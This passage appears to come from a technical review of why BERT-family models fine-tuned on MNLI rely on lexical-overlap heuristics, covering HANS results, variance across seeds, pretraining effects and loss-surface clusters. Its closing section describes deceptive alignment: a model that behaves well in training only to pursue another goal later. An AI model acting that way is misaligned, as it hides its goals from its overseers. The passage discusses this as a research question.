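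For T5, however, Lovering and colleagues found that the MDL of the target alone was a better predictor than the ratio, with a correlation of −0.91. They also caution that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. One way to test this would be to train a model on an intermediate task such as parsing, check that syntactic features have become more extractable, and then see whether the model relies on them more.

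The measure is also closer to the outcome than the word "probing" suggests. Many probing studies keep the pretrained weights fixed, but Lovering and colleagues let all of them change when calculating MDL, so their measure is roughly how quickly fine-tuning picks up a feature in isolation. This speed usefully predicts what happens when two features compete, but it does not explain why one is faster to learn.

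### Overlap against word order

Applied to HANS, the account explains how BERT can encode information about subjects and objects without using it. To detect overlap, a network only has to find each word of the hypothesis in the premise. To judge a pair in which the subject and object are swapped, it has to identify the verb's subject and object in both sentences and check whether they match. This comparison probably takes more examples to learn, and MNLI contains few pairs in which it would change the answer. Lovering and colleagues did not measure the MDL of overlap or of entailment, so this explanation is an application of their theory, not one of their findings.

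The account also only partly explains the effect of the inversions. Adding 405 pairs raises the share of exceptions in the training data from 0.07% to at most 0.17%, which seems too small a change to produce a rise from 19% to 100% on the swaps. The kind of exception may matter more than the rate. A model can fit about half of MNLI's own exceptions by detecting an unmatched negation, but it has few ways to fit the inversions without comparing the two sentences' word order. Lovering and colleagues assume a single spurious feature and a single target, whereas a model trained on MNLI can use a second shortcut to handle exceptions to the first.

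Entailment also involves more than one feature. Roles may be easy for a model to extract from simple active sentences, harder from passives, and harder still when it must combine them with the meaning of a word like "unless". The varied results of Min and colleagues would then reflect different degrees of extractability rather than a sharp line between syntax that BERT has and syntax it lacks.

### Whether the preference exists before fine-tuning

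In a fill-in-the-blank test, *Looking at the Overlooked* found that BERT did not favour "entailment" for overlapping sentences before it had seen any NLI labels, even though pretraining may make overlap easy to extract. The accuracy gap between the two halves of HANS opened during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 16 examples, BERT averaged 73% on pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise and 34% on pairs where it does not, with standard deviations of 14 to 17 points across runs. With 64 examples, it averaged 99% and 1%.

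BERT's near-equal scores before fine-tuning were also close to 50%, so it may have been mostly guessing. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021), whose method Rajaee and colleagues followed, is a better test because it used the large version of RoBERTa. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, along with the smaller BERT's.

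| Model | MNLI before | MNLI after | HANS before | HANS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 51.1 | 84.3 | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| BERT, smaller | 43.5 | 63.2 | 55.9 | 50.1 |

RoBERTa thus became much better at MNLI and worse at HANS. Favoring one label regardless of the pair would give an overall HANS accuracy of 50%, so the score of 62.6% before fine-tuning means that RoBERTa could distinguish some valid inferences from invalid ones despite complete overlap. After fine-tuning, its median accuracy on lexical overlap pairs was below 10% when the hypothesis did not follow from the premise and 100% when it did. Three other wordings of the blank gave the same pattern.

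Training on more examples also meant more updates, so Utama and colleagues tested whether the number of updates explained the lower accuracy on HANS. When they fine-tuned on a fixed set for longer, accuracy on the invalid HANS pairs dropped in the first few passes, then stayed roughly level. For a similar number of updates, the model trained on 32 examples per label did better on HANS than the one trained on 512. They concluded that the amount of data mattered more than the number of updates, perhaps because a larger sample contains more pairs that support the heuristic.

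Their explanation is that fine-tuning damages useful knowledge from pretraining, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, they added a penalty for moving the weights θᵢ away from their pretrained values θᵢ*:

L = αL_FT + (1 − α)(λ/2) Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_FT is the ordinary loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α rises during training so that the ordinary loss gradually dominates. With 512 examples per label, the penalty raised RoBERTa's HANS accuracy from 54.8% to 60.2% and lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.3% to 82.7%. It also raised accuracy on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparison sentences from 50.1% to 55.4%. Freezing the lowest 18 of the model's 24 layers had a similar effect on HANS, but it lowered accuracy by almost eight points on MNLI and also reduced it on the comparison sentences.

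These results suggest that fine-tuning fails to connect some syntactic information to the label and also weakens a connection that the fill-in-the-blank format had provided. They do not show that the information itself disappears. Min and colleagues included inversions in the training data from the start, so BERT's success with them could mean either that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the information intact or that the inversions kept it from being lost. Fine-tuning an already biased model on inversions, and counting how many it needs, would help to separate these possibilities.

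Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the overlap bias does not come from pretraining. This is true of the preference for a label, which appears only with labelled examples, but pretraining also affects which rule a model learns from those examples. BERT became biased after a few dozen pairs, even balanced ones, so a tendency to generalize from overlap could have existed before fine-tuning without showing in its answers.

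### How more pretraining changes the preferred feature

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, directly tested whether pretraining affects what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the smaller of the published RoBERTa models, which they estimate was pretrained on 30 billion words.

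They then fine-tuned the models on 20 tasks, each of which paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence with the first label had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences with the second label had neither. A model could therefore use either feature to label every training sentence correctly. Each test sentence had either an "-ing" main verb or the word "the", but not both. The test sentences also came from different templates from the training sentences, so a model could not succeed by memorising sentence patterns.

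In control tasks with only one feature, most models could learn both linguistic and surface features. Even the models pretrained on 1 million words learned some linguistic features almost perfectly, though others, such as whether a sentence contains an adjective, took about 100 million words. But when a linguistic and a surface feature both fitted the labels, all twelve new models mostly relied on the surface feature. Only the published RoBERTa relied on the linguistic feature with any regularity, and it still used the surface feature much of the time.

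The models also differed in how many exceptions it took to switch them from the surface feature to the linguistic one. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with sentences that contradicted the surface feature. The models with 1 billion words of pretraining typically switched between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those with 10 million or 100 million words between 0.3% and 1%. The models with 1 million words never fully switched. In one task, the published RoBERTa switched with only ten exceptions among 10,000 training sentences.

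This agrees with the results of Lovering and colleagues in that a model with more pretraining needs less evidence to prefer the better feature. It also suggests why BERT could do well on Goldberg's test and badly on HANS. BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words, which is far more than these models needed to represent simple syntactic features, but close to the lower end of the range of 1 billion to 30 billion words in which they began to prefer those features.

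The comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining data, because the published RoBERTa was also trained on more varied text, including news and web pages, and was larger than some of the new models. Results also depended on the surface feature. Most models readily ignored sentence length but tended strongly to rely on whether a sentence was capitalised like a title. Warstadt and colleagues did not test word overlap, but they expect NLI to require more pretraining than their tasks because whether one sentence follows from another depends on syntax, word meaning and world knowledge together.

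## How much the heuristics vary between training runs

Pretraining affects which features a model relies on, but models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can also rely on different features. McCoy and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning one pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times and testing each model on HANS. The runs differed only in the seed, which set the order of the training pairs and the classifier's starting weights.

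Earlier experiments had found such variation in artificial tasks. Weber and colleagues, for example, trained 50 networks to replace symbols in sequences. All scored above 99% on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on the most variable out-of-distribution test ranged from almost 0% to over 90%. The designers of these tasks had deliberately left certain kinds of example out of the training data. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether the same variation would appear with a natural-language dataset not designed to be ambiguous.

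### Scores on MNLI and HANS

The 100 models behaved very similarly on MNLI. Their accuracy on the matched development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average. If their errors had been independent, two models with 84% accuracy would have agreed on at most 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of the pairs. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on 526.

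Some of those 526 pairs have doubtful labels, and others require counting or knowledge of the world, such as the length of a forearm. A few have high lexical overlap. In one of these, a man in the premise leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, but in the hypothesis he borrows Whitebelly. None of the models labelled this pair a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues take such errors as further evidence that the models had learned the lexical overlap heuristic.

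The table gives the HANS results of the 100 runs in percent.

| HANS pairs | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment: lexical overlap | 93 | 96 | 98 | 1 |
| Entailment: subsequence | 98 | 99 | 100 | under 1 |
| Entailment: constituent | 96 | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| Non-entailment: lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| Non-entailment: subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
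| Non-entailment: constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

Scores varied widely between training runs only on the lexical overlap pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise. The next table gives results for eleven of the fifteen non-entailment subcases. Its last column gives the score of the single BERT model in the original HANS study.

| Non-entailment subcase | Lowest | Mean | Highest | BERT in the original study |
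|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0 | 19 | 66 | 0 |
| Prepositional phrase (lexical overlap) | 4 | 41 | 76 | 25 |
| Relative clause (lexical overlap) | 9 | 33 | 67 | 18 |
| Conjunction of two nouns | 12 | 45 | 72 | 39 |
| Passive | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| MV/RR | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NP/Z | 2 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Clause after a word like "unless" | 14 | 41 | 70 | 50 |
| Main clause next to such a clause | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
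| Clause under a verb like "said" | 2 | 17 | 42 | 22 |
| Clause joined by "or" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The group averages obscure some of the variation. Scores on clauses after words like "unless" ranged from 14% to 70% across runs, almost as widely as scores on conjunctions. The average for the constituent pairs varied much less because it also includes constructions on which every run scored close to 0%.

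None of the 100 models learned to handle passives. The best rejected only 4% of the hypotheses that reverse who did what in a passive sentence. The subsequence pairs were also difficult for every model. The highest scores on the three subcases missing from the table were 5% on NP/S, 23% on relative clauses in the subject and 35% on prepositional phrases in the subject, all below the 50% expected from guessing.

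Min and colleagues also found that adding swapped examples barely helped with passives. Even on active sentences, the best models were unreliable, since a score of 66% on subject-object swaps is only modestly better than guessing.

### Why MNLI accuracy does not separate the runs

MNLI contains too few exceptions to the overlap heuristic. At the rate that McCoy and colleagues found in the training set, the development set would contain

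9,815 × 261 / 392,702 ≈ 6.5,

or about 7 pairs. A model that got all 7 right would score 0.07 percentage points higher than one that got all 7 wrong. The gap between the best and worst of the 100 runs was 1.2 points, or nearly 120 pairs, so ordinary variation would completely hide this difference. Tu and colleagues' broader count of 727 exceptions in the training set corresponds to about 18 development pairs, or 0.19 points, which is still too few.

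Choosing the run with the best MNLI score is therefore a poor way to find a model that relies less on overlap. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) tested the similar choice of when to stop training. They fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and MNLI together with ten seeds and saved a copy of the model every 500 updates. Picking the copy with the best MNLI accuracy from each run gave an average accuracy of 61.6% on a fifth of HANS. Picking by accuracy on the other four fifths of HANS raised that average to 64.3%.

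The standard deviation between seeds hardly changed, at 1.57 points with the first method and 1.51 with the second. Even using HANS pairs made from the same templates to help choose did not bring the runs much closer together.

### Independent errors and shared ones

The runs' scores could differ because each model might make its own scattered mistakes, or because whole groups of answers might change together from one run to the next. Zhou and colleagues separated the two by splitting the variance in accuracy into two parts.

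Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run labels pair i correctly and 0 if it does not. The run's accuracy on N pairs is A = (1/N) Σ Cᵢ, and its variance over seeds is

Var(A) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

The variance Var(Cᵢ) shows how often the answer to pair i changes between runs. The covariance Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) shows whether runs that get pair i right also tend to get pair j right. If errors are independent, every covariance is zero and only the variances remain. Their contribution shrinks as the test set grows, because independent errors average out.

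The 5,000 lexical overlap pairs whose hypothesis does not follow provide a worked example. The 100 runs averaged 28% on them. If every pair had a 28% chance of being labelled correctly, independently of the others, each Var(Cᵢ) would be 0.28 × 0.72 ≈ 0.20, and the standard deviation of the accuracy would be

√(0.20 / 5,000) ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points. Nearly all the runs would then score between 26% and 30%. If some pairs were harder than others, the expected deviation would be smaller still, because answers that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong vary less. The observed deviation was 12 points, about 19 times as large, so covariance must account for more than 99% of the variance.

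The runs must therefore differ in something that affects many pairs at once, though it need not determine every answer. An average correlation of about 0.07 between the answers to two pairs is enough to produce a deviation of 12 points, because 5,000 pairs form about 12.5 million combinations of two, and their small covariances add up.

A run that did well on swaps usually also did well on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions. The standard deviations across runs were 17 points for swaps, 18 for prepositional phrases, 14 for relative clauses, 15 for conjunctions and 1 for passives. The overall lexical overlap score is the average of these five subcases. Its standard deviation would have been about 6 points if the subcase scores had been uncorrelated, and 13 if they had been perfectly correlated. The actual figure was 12, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.8.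 One would expect such a correlation if the runs differed in how far they followed a common rule.

The better runs distinguished valid from invalid inferences much more clearly. The run that scored 55% on the invalid hypotheses accepted 45% of them, while the run that scored 5% accepted 95%. Accuracy on the valid lexical overlap pairs never fell below 93% in any run. A general readiness to answer "non-entailment" is unlikely to be the common factor, because a model that simply rejected more hypotheses would also reject more of the valid ones.

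However, the weaker models' probabilities might still have distinguished the two kinds. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether the runs used different information or differed in how strongly that information affected the label.

### How far the test set itself causes the variation

Zhou and colleagues calculated both parts of the variance for their ten BERT runs on many test sets. The table gives four of their results as standard deviations in percentage points. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total, apart from rounding. EQUATE tests reasoning about quantities, with one part taken from natural text and another built artificially.

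| Test set | Total | Independent errors | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| EQUATE, natural | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| EQUATE, synthetic | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

Independent errors account for slightly more than half of the variance on MNLI but less than 1% on HANS. The total of 1.51 points on HANS refers to accuracy on the whole test set, while the 12 points that McCoy and colleagues found refer only to the lexical overlap pairs whose hypothesis does not follow. Those pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so a change of 12 points on them moves the overall score by only 2.

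ESIM, the older recurrent network, was much more stable on HANS, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Its average score was 49.9%, about what a model would get by labeling every example as entailment, so stable scores on HANS can mean that all the runs fail in the same way. The six pretrained models that Zhou and colleagues tested, including larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, averaged between 62% and 76%, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points.

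Part of the covariance comes from the way HANS was built. A model that correctly answers one of a thousand pairs made from similar templates will probably answer most of the others correctly too. Zhou and colleagues measured how the answers to different pairs changed together during training. On HANS, they found blocks of strongly correlated answers that matched the templates, while on MNLI the correlations were low throughout. The two parts of EQUATE show the same contrast between artificial and natural sentences.

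A more varied test set would probably give steadier scores, but it would not make the models more alike. Two models could follow different rules for many constructions and still get similar totals if the differences cancelled out. On the lexical overlap pairs, the differences did not cancel out, because scores on four of the five constructions were correlated across models.

Zhou and colleagues also point to two highly correlated HANS examples, but these are weaker evidence than their totals. In one, the hypothesis comes from a clause after "though", and in the other from a clause after "thought that". BERT's answers to them had a covariance of 0.278, the largest in the dataset and the highest that ten runs can produce. This value occurs whenever the same five runs get both examples right and the other five get both wrong. Ten runs can split into five right and five wrong in only 252 ways,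 while the 30,000 HANS examples form about 450 million pairs, so many pairs would reach the maximum by chance.

### Variation on ordinary test data

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that fine-tuning often does not produce models of very different quality, which makes the variation on HANS more surprising. To find out whether a seed with a high test score gives a better model or one that happens to suit the test examples, Jordan estimated how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar test data. Independent errors would average out on such a test set, so his estimate is the covariance part of the variance multiplied by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of test examples.

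Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would have produced 0.145. He estimated that the networks' accuracy on unlimited data would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. When he split the test set in half, the quarter of the networks that did best on one half were on average only 0.02 points better than the rest on the other half. Keeping the best of many runs would therefore have raised the reported score without producing a noticeably better classifier.

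How much training runs really differ in quality depends on the model and the training. Jordan fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small dataset for recognising paraphrases. For the smaller BERT, the test score had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated deviation on an unlimited test set was only 0.21. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences in quality. This fits Devlin and colleagues' earlier observation that fine-tuning the larger model on small datasets was unstable.

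Real differences between training runs also appeared when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. By his estimate, their accuracy varied by 0.034 points on more images of the same kind and by 0.257 points on sketches of the same classes. He leaves open why changing the data has this effect.

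HANS results may vary between runs partly because exceptions to the heuristic are too rare in MNLI to affect the loss much. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the loss has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small random differences determine which one a run ends up in.

They varied the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples together, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of a network's starting weights produced about as much variation as changing the whole seed. Jordan repeated their experiment and found that this depended on the length of training. If BERT is similarly sensitive, the variation on HANS need not come from anything particular to the classifier's weights or the order of the examples.

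### Repeating the pretraining

All 100 runs started from the BERT weights that Google released, so McCoy and colleagues could not tell how much the result depended on that pretraining run. They suspected that repeating the pretraining would make the models vary even more. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained 25 new copies of the smaller BERT, each with different random starting weights and a different order of pretraining data. They then fine-tuned each copy on MNLI five times.

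The table gives the average percentage of cases in which two models fine-tuned with different seeds gave the same answer.

| Test pairs | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2 | 88.1 |
| HANS, non-entailment pairs | 88.3 | 81.9 |

Models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run agreed on 93.6% of the MNLI pairs, close to the 93.1% that McCoy and colleagues found with the released weights. Repeating the pretraining as well raised disagreement from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI and from 11.7% to 18.1% on the HANS non-entailment pairs. Sellam and colleagues stress that the effect is larger on HANS. It is larger in percentage points (6.4 against 3.5), but both are increases of about 55% over the disagreement from fine-tuning alone.

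These agreement rates are also high partly because the models fail on the same constructions. For example, two models that label every reversed passive as entailment agree on all of those pairs.

Accuracy on the HANS non-entailment pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining runs. This figure covers all three heuristics, so it is not directly comparable with the 5% to 55% range that McCoy and colleagues found for lexical overlap alone.

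The released BERT may be unusual in some respects. It did better than all 25 copies on a dataset of paraphrased questions and worse than all of them on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. Sellam and colleagues could not reproduce its results on every task with a single set of training choices, so some of the difference may come from the training procedure rather than chance. Either way, 100 fine-tuning runs from the released weights are better evidence about that one pretrained model than about BERT models in general.

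### What one run can establish

Sellam and colleagues distinguish a model artifact, which is one set of trained weights, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, training data and loss. The original HANS study fine-tuned BERT once. Its results show that a BERT model can reach 84% on MNLI while accepting nearly all of the invalid hypotheses in HANS, but they are weaker evidence of how often fine-tuning BERT on MNLI produces such a model.

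That first BERT was fairly typical. It scored 16% on the lexical overlap pairs whose hypothesis does not follow, one standard deviation below the later mean of 28%, and its scores on the other two groups were close to the later means.

Scores on single subcases could be much more misleading. The model originally scored 0% on both subject-object swaps and passives, so no one could have predicted from those scores that only the passives would stay near zero in later runs.

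The later runs also make a lucky seed an unlikely explanation for the gains from adding HANS-like training data. After McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs of other constructions, BERT scored 100% on swaps, 97% on prepositional phrases and 84% on relative clauses. The best of the 100 ordinary runs reached only 66%, 76% and 67%.

Averaging over several runs reduces the uncertainty slowly, because the standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error is about 7 points for three runs, 5 for five runs and 4 for ten. Researchers would need about 22 runs to estimate the average score on the lexical overlap pairs to within 5 points with 95% confidence. Adding more HANS pairs would not help, since independent errors on individual pairs contribute almost nothing to the variation.

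Recent studies still often use only a few training runs. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents an automated method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers and reducing their influence. For comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava also fine-tuned BERT on MNLI without this method, using three seeds. On pairs whose hypothesis does not follow, these models averaged 9.5% for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequence and 5.3% for constituent. The standard deviation for lexical overlap was 9.8 points, slightly more than the average, so the highest and lowest of the three scores were at least 17 points apart.

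The average of 9.5% is also 18 points below the average of the 100 earlier runs. With a standard error of 7 points, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The training settings differed considerably. Ravuru and Srivastava made up to five passes through MNLI but used batches of 1,024 pairs, so the model received at most about 1,900 updates instead of the usual 37,000 or so. Their experiment shows that a HANS score for "BERT fine-tuned on MNLI" depends on more than the seed, though it does not show which setting lowered the scores.

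The small number of seeds matters most when Ravuru and Srivastava compare the untreated models with treated ones. One method trains BERT together with a simple model that sees only the shortcuts, to reduce how much BERT learns them. It raised average accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs from 9.5% to 54.3%. This 45-point gain is large even compared with the standard deviation of 19 points between the treated runs. Another method, which fine-tunes BERT on groups of examples balanced for the shortcuts, reached 27.2%. Its 18-point gain has a standard error of about 12, so three seeds are too few to show that the method helped on these pairs.

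## Where the differing runs end up on the loss surface

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss has many equally attractive minima. If so, two changes would make the 100 BERT runs more alike. A model with stronger inductive biases (built-in preferences for some rules over others) would favour some minima, and a training set with more constructions would leave fewer minima that don't account for all of them. McCoy and colleagues did not examine the minima, but they published the weights of all 100 models, so other researchers could examine them.

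### Loss surfaces and barriers

A loss surface gives the loss for every setting of a network's weights. With two weights, it would look like a landscape in which the weights are the map coordinates and the loss is the altitude. BERT's surface has 110 million coordinates. Training moves downhill on it, and a minimum is a point from which every small step leads up. Two runs with the same loss are at the same altitude, but they may lie in the same valley, called a basin, or in separate basins with a ridge between them.

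A simple way to look for a ridge is to walk in a straight line from one model to the other. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two trained models, the points on the line are

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0.5, for example, every weight is the average of its values in the two models. Researchers measure the loss, L, of these in-between models without training them. If the loss does not rise between the two original models, they have linear mode connectivity.

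The barrier height measures how far the loss rises above a straight line drawn between the losses of the two models:

BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [L(θ_α) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

If the two models have losses of 0.50 and 0.54 and the loss halfway is 0.70, the barrier there is 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18.

Barrier height can miss a ridge that is lower than the end points. If the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.50, 0.30, 0.46, 0.30 and 0.50, the barrier height is 0 because the loss never exceeds 0.50, even though the line crosses two valleys. The convexity gap detects such ridges because it is the greatest barrier height between any two points on the line. In this example, the loss rises from 0.30 at the second point to 0.46 at the third and returns to 0.30 at the fourth, so the convexity gap is 0.16.

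Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) introduced the convexity gap in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* to study the 100 MNLI models. They measured the loss at every tenth of each line between two models' weights, using 512 sentence pairs from the MNLI development set. They had reason to expect no barriers, because Neyshabur and colleagues had found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were linearly connected, and the 100 BERT runs also shared their pretrained weights.

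### Two clusters of runs

Juneja and colleagues first compared the five runs that scored highest and the five that scored lowest on lexical overlap pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise. The high scorers were connected to one another, as were the low scorers. But between a high scorer and a low scorer, the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs rose and then fell, so the ridge appears even without HANS data.

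On the lines between low-scoring models, the loss on the lexical overlap pairs unexpectedly fell well below its value at either end, so their basin contains models that generalize better than the ones training produced. But accuracy did not always improve as the loss fell, since the loss also falls when a model gives the same wrong answers with less confidence.

Juneja and colleagues then calculated the convexity gap for every pair of runs and grouped the runs with spectral clustering, a method that needs only the distances between items. This produced two clusters, one of 88 models and one of 12. The table gives each cluster's average accuracy in percent, with standard deviations in brackets.

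| Test pairs | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) |
| HANS, lexical overlap, non-entailment | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) |

Juneja and colleagues found that the sharpness of a model's minimum predicted HANS accuracy much less well than the clusters did. They measured sharpness by searching a tiny region around each model for the highest loss they could find. The test addresses a possible objection that the low scorers merely sit in sharper minima, where the loss rises steeply in every direction, so that any line leaving them would seem to cross a barrier. Some researchers also associate sharp minima with poor generalization, though others dispute this.

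Cluster membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in HANS accuracy. Based on the figures in the table, the variance between the two clusters is 0.88 × 0.12 × 20.5² ≈ 44 squared percentage points, while the variance within them is about 108. The larger cluster alone has a standard deviation of 11 points, nearly as large as that of all 100 runs together.

A model's position relative to the two clusters predicts its behaviour better than cluster membership does. Models in the larger cluster that lay near its boundary behaved somewhat more like those in the smaller one. Juneja and colleagues measured the difference between each model's distances from the two cluster centres. This difference correlated with HANS accuracy at −0.65 when they used 256 MNLI pairs, and more strongly when they used all 512. Even the weaker correlation corresponds to 42% of the variance. The models are therefore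 closer to a continuous range with a ridge of higher loss across it than to two uniform groups.

### What the clusters have in common and where they differ

The smaller cluster did worse on lexical overlap, but models that scored high on constituent pairs whose premise does not entail the hypothesis tended to belong to it. Across the 100 runs, success on these constituent pairs also correlated with lower MNLI accuracy.

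Juneja and colleagues conclude that the two clusters follow different heuristics. They call the larger cluster syntax-aware because a model must represent some grammar to treat constituents specially. They say the smaller cluster behaves like a bag-of-words model, and conjecture that it avoids the constituent heuristic because it failed to learn syntax.

The labels slightly oversimplify the models' behavior. Because the heuristics are nested, a model that followed only the lexical overlap heuristic would also accept every constituent. The models in the smaller cluster rejected a few constituents, so they must have used some other cue, possibly single words such as "unless" and "probably", which even the bag-of-words model DA could use. The label "syntax-aware" also overstates the other cluster's use of syntax, since its models still accepted 70% of the invalid lexical overlap hypotheses.

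Another explanation is that the larger cluster contains better models overall. Its advantage on MNLI is only half a percentage point, but MNLI scores vary so little that this is a large difference. The gap between the two clusters' averages is 2.5 standard deviations of the larger cluster on MNLI and 1.9 on HANS, so by this measure MNLI accuracy separates the clusters better than HANS accuracy does.

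Juneja and colleagues instead emphasize that even the best of the 12 models was 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS, compared with 1.0 on MNLI. That small difference is weak evidence that the clusters reflect generalization more than quality. The constituent results are better evidence, since a cluster of generally better models should not do worse on them. The MNLI comparison also has a technical problem, because the accuracies and the convexity gaps come from the same development set.

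Grouping the models by plain distance between their weights produced equally clear clusters. Juneja and colleagues therefore allow that this distance might matter for generalization, rather than the barrier, and that the basins might only keep the models apart. They also checked whether the two clusters contained the same solutions with their neurons in a different order, which would create a barrier without a real difference, but a neuron-matching method found nothing to reorder.

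### Ridges with a way around them

The minima are connected, despite the ridge. Juneja and colleagues easily found bent paths between a low scorer and a high scorer along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. Such paths are normal for neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains that researchers once expected repeated training runs to end in isolated minima, but then found curves of low loss between them. The models along such a curve make different predictions on test data, so they compute different functions.

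On the bent path between the two BERT runs, the loss on the lexical overlap pairs rose to a peak, but the MNLI loss did not. The path therefore contains many models that fit MNLI equally well but rely on overlap even more than the runs at its two ends. This modifies the original conjecture about separate valleys, because models within a connected region of nearly equal MNLI loss can also have very different HANS scores.

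How fine-tuning starts may affect which part of the region a run reaches. Juneja and colleagues first trained only the classifier, with BERT's weights fixed, and then fine-tuned the whole model. Training the classifier alone is a convex problem with a single lowest loss, so all the runs began full fine-tuning from about the same point. The convexity gaps shrank and the strong clustering disappeared, but HANS scores changed only slightly.

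This suggests that the classifier's random starting weights contribute to the clusters, though they may not be the only cause. Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT 48 times to judge whether sentences are grammatical, changing only the order of the training data. Barriers separated one model from all the others, and that model did better than the rest on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

### Whether a run can leave its basin

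Juneja and colleagues tested whether low-scoring models would cross to the other basin with more training, using a different task. They fine-tuned 100 BERT models to recognise paraphrases among Quora questions and compared them at three stages of training. Some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. In principle, one could therefore predict early in training where many of the runs would end up.

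It is uncertain how far this applies to the heuristics in HANS, because Juneja and colleagues did not follow the MNLI models through training. The paraphrase clusters also differed little in the behavior that was supposed to distinguish them, averaging F1 scores of 43.6 and 42.4 on PAWS, whose question pairs share their words. On ordinary Quora questions they averaged 87.9 and 87.2, which are seven standard deviations apart. Juneja and colleagues say that reliance on overlap may not be the right description of how these clusters differ.

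### Comparing the layers of two runs

A model's position on the loss surface does not show which part of the network differs. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for that part in the ten best and ten worst of the 100 runs, again ranked by score on the lexical overlap pairs.

Their main method was model stitching. They fed the output of one model's first layers directly into the remaining layers of another and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI. If the two models represent sentences the same way at the point where they are joined, the combination should work as well as either model alone.

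Brown and colleagues compared 190 pairs of models by joining the first layers of one to the remaining layers of the other. Accuracy hardly fell for any pair when the join was in the early layers. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model (more than nine of BERT's twelve), accuracy fell markedly for pairs of one high scorer and one low scorer, but hardly at all for pairs from the same group.

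The second method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the layers' outputs statistically. For models f and g,

CKA = ‖C_fg‖² / (‖C_ff‖ ‖C_gg‖),

where C_fg contains the covariances between the features of f and those of g over a set of inputs, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Identical features give a value of 1. CKA also separated mixed pairs from matched ones only in the later layers.

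Brown and colleagues infer that all the runs build similar features in their early layers and differ in the final ones. This fits the evidence that BERT represents more syntax than it uses after fine-tuning. But they measured the stitched models only on MNLI. Testing them on HANS would show more directly whether a high-scoring run's last layers improve the answers when given a low-scoring run's early features. They also left out the 80 runs with scores in the middle, so the study cannot show whether the difference in the later layers is gradual or sudden.

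### The debate about path dependence

AI alignment researchers took an interest in these results because they face a similar problem. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger considers a model that behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. During training, it would behave the same as a model with the intended goal, just as BERT runs that rely on overlap to different degrees have nearly the same MNLI accuracy. Which of the two models emerges then depends on the inductive biases of training.

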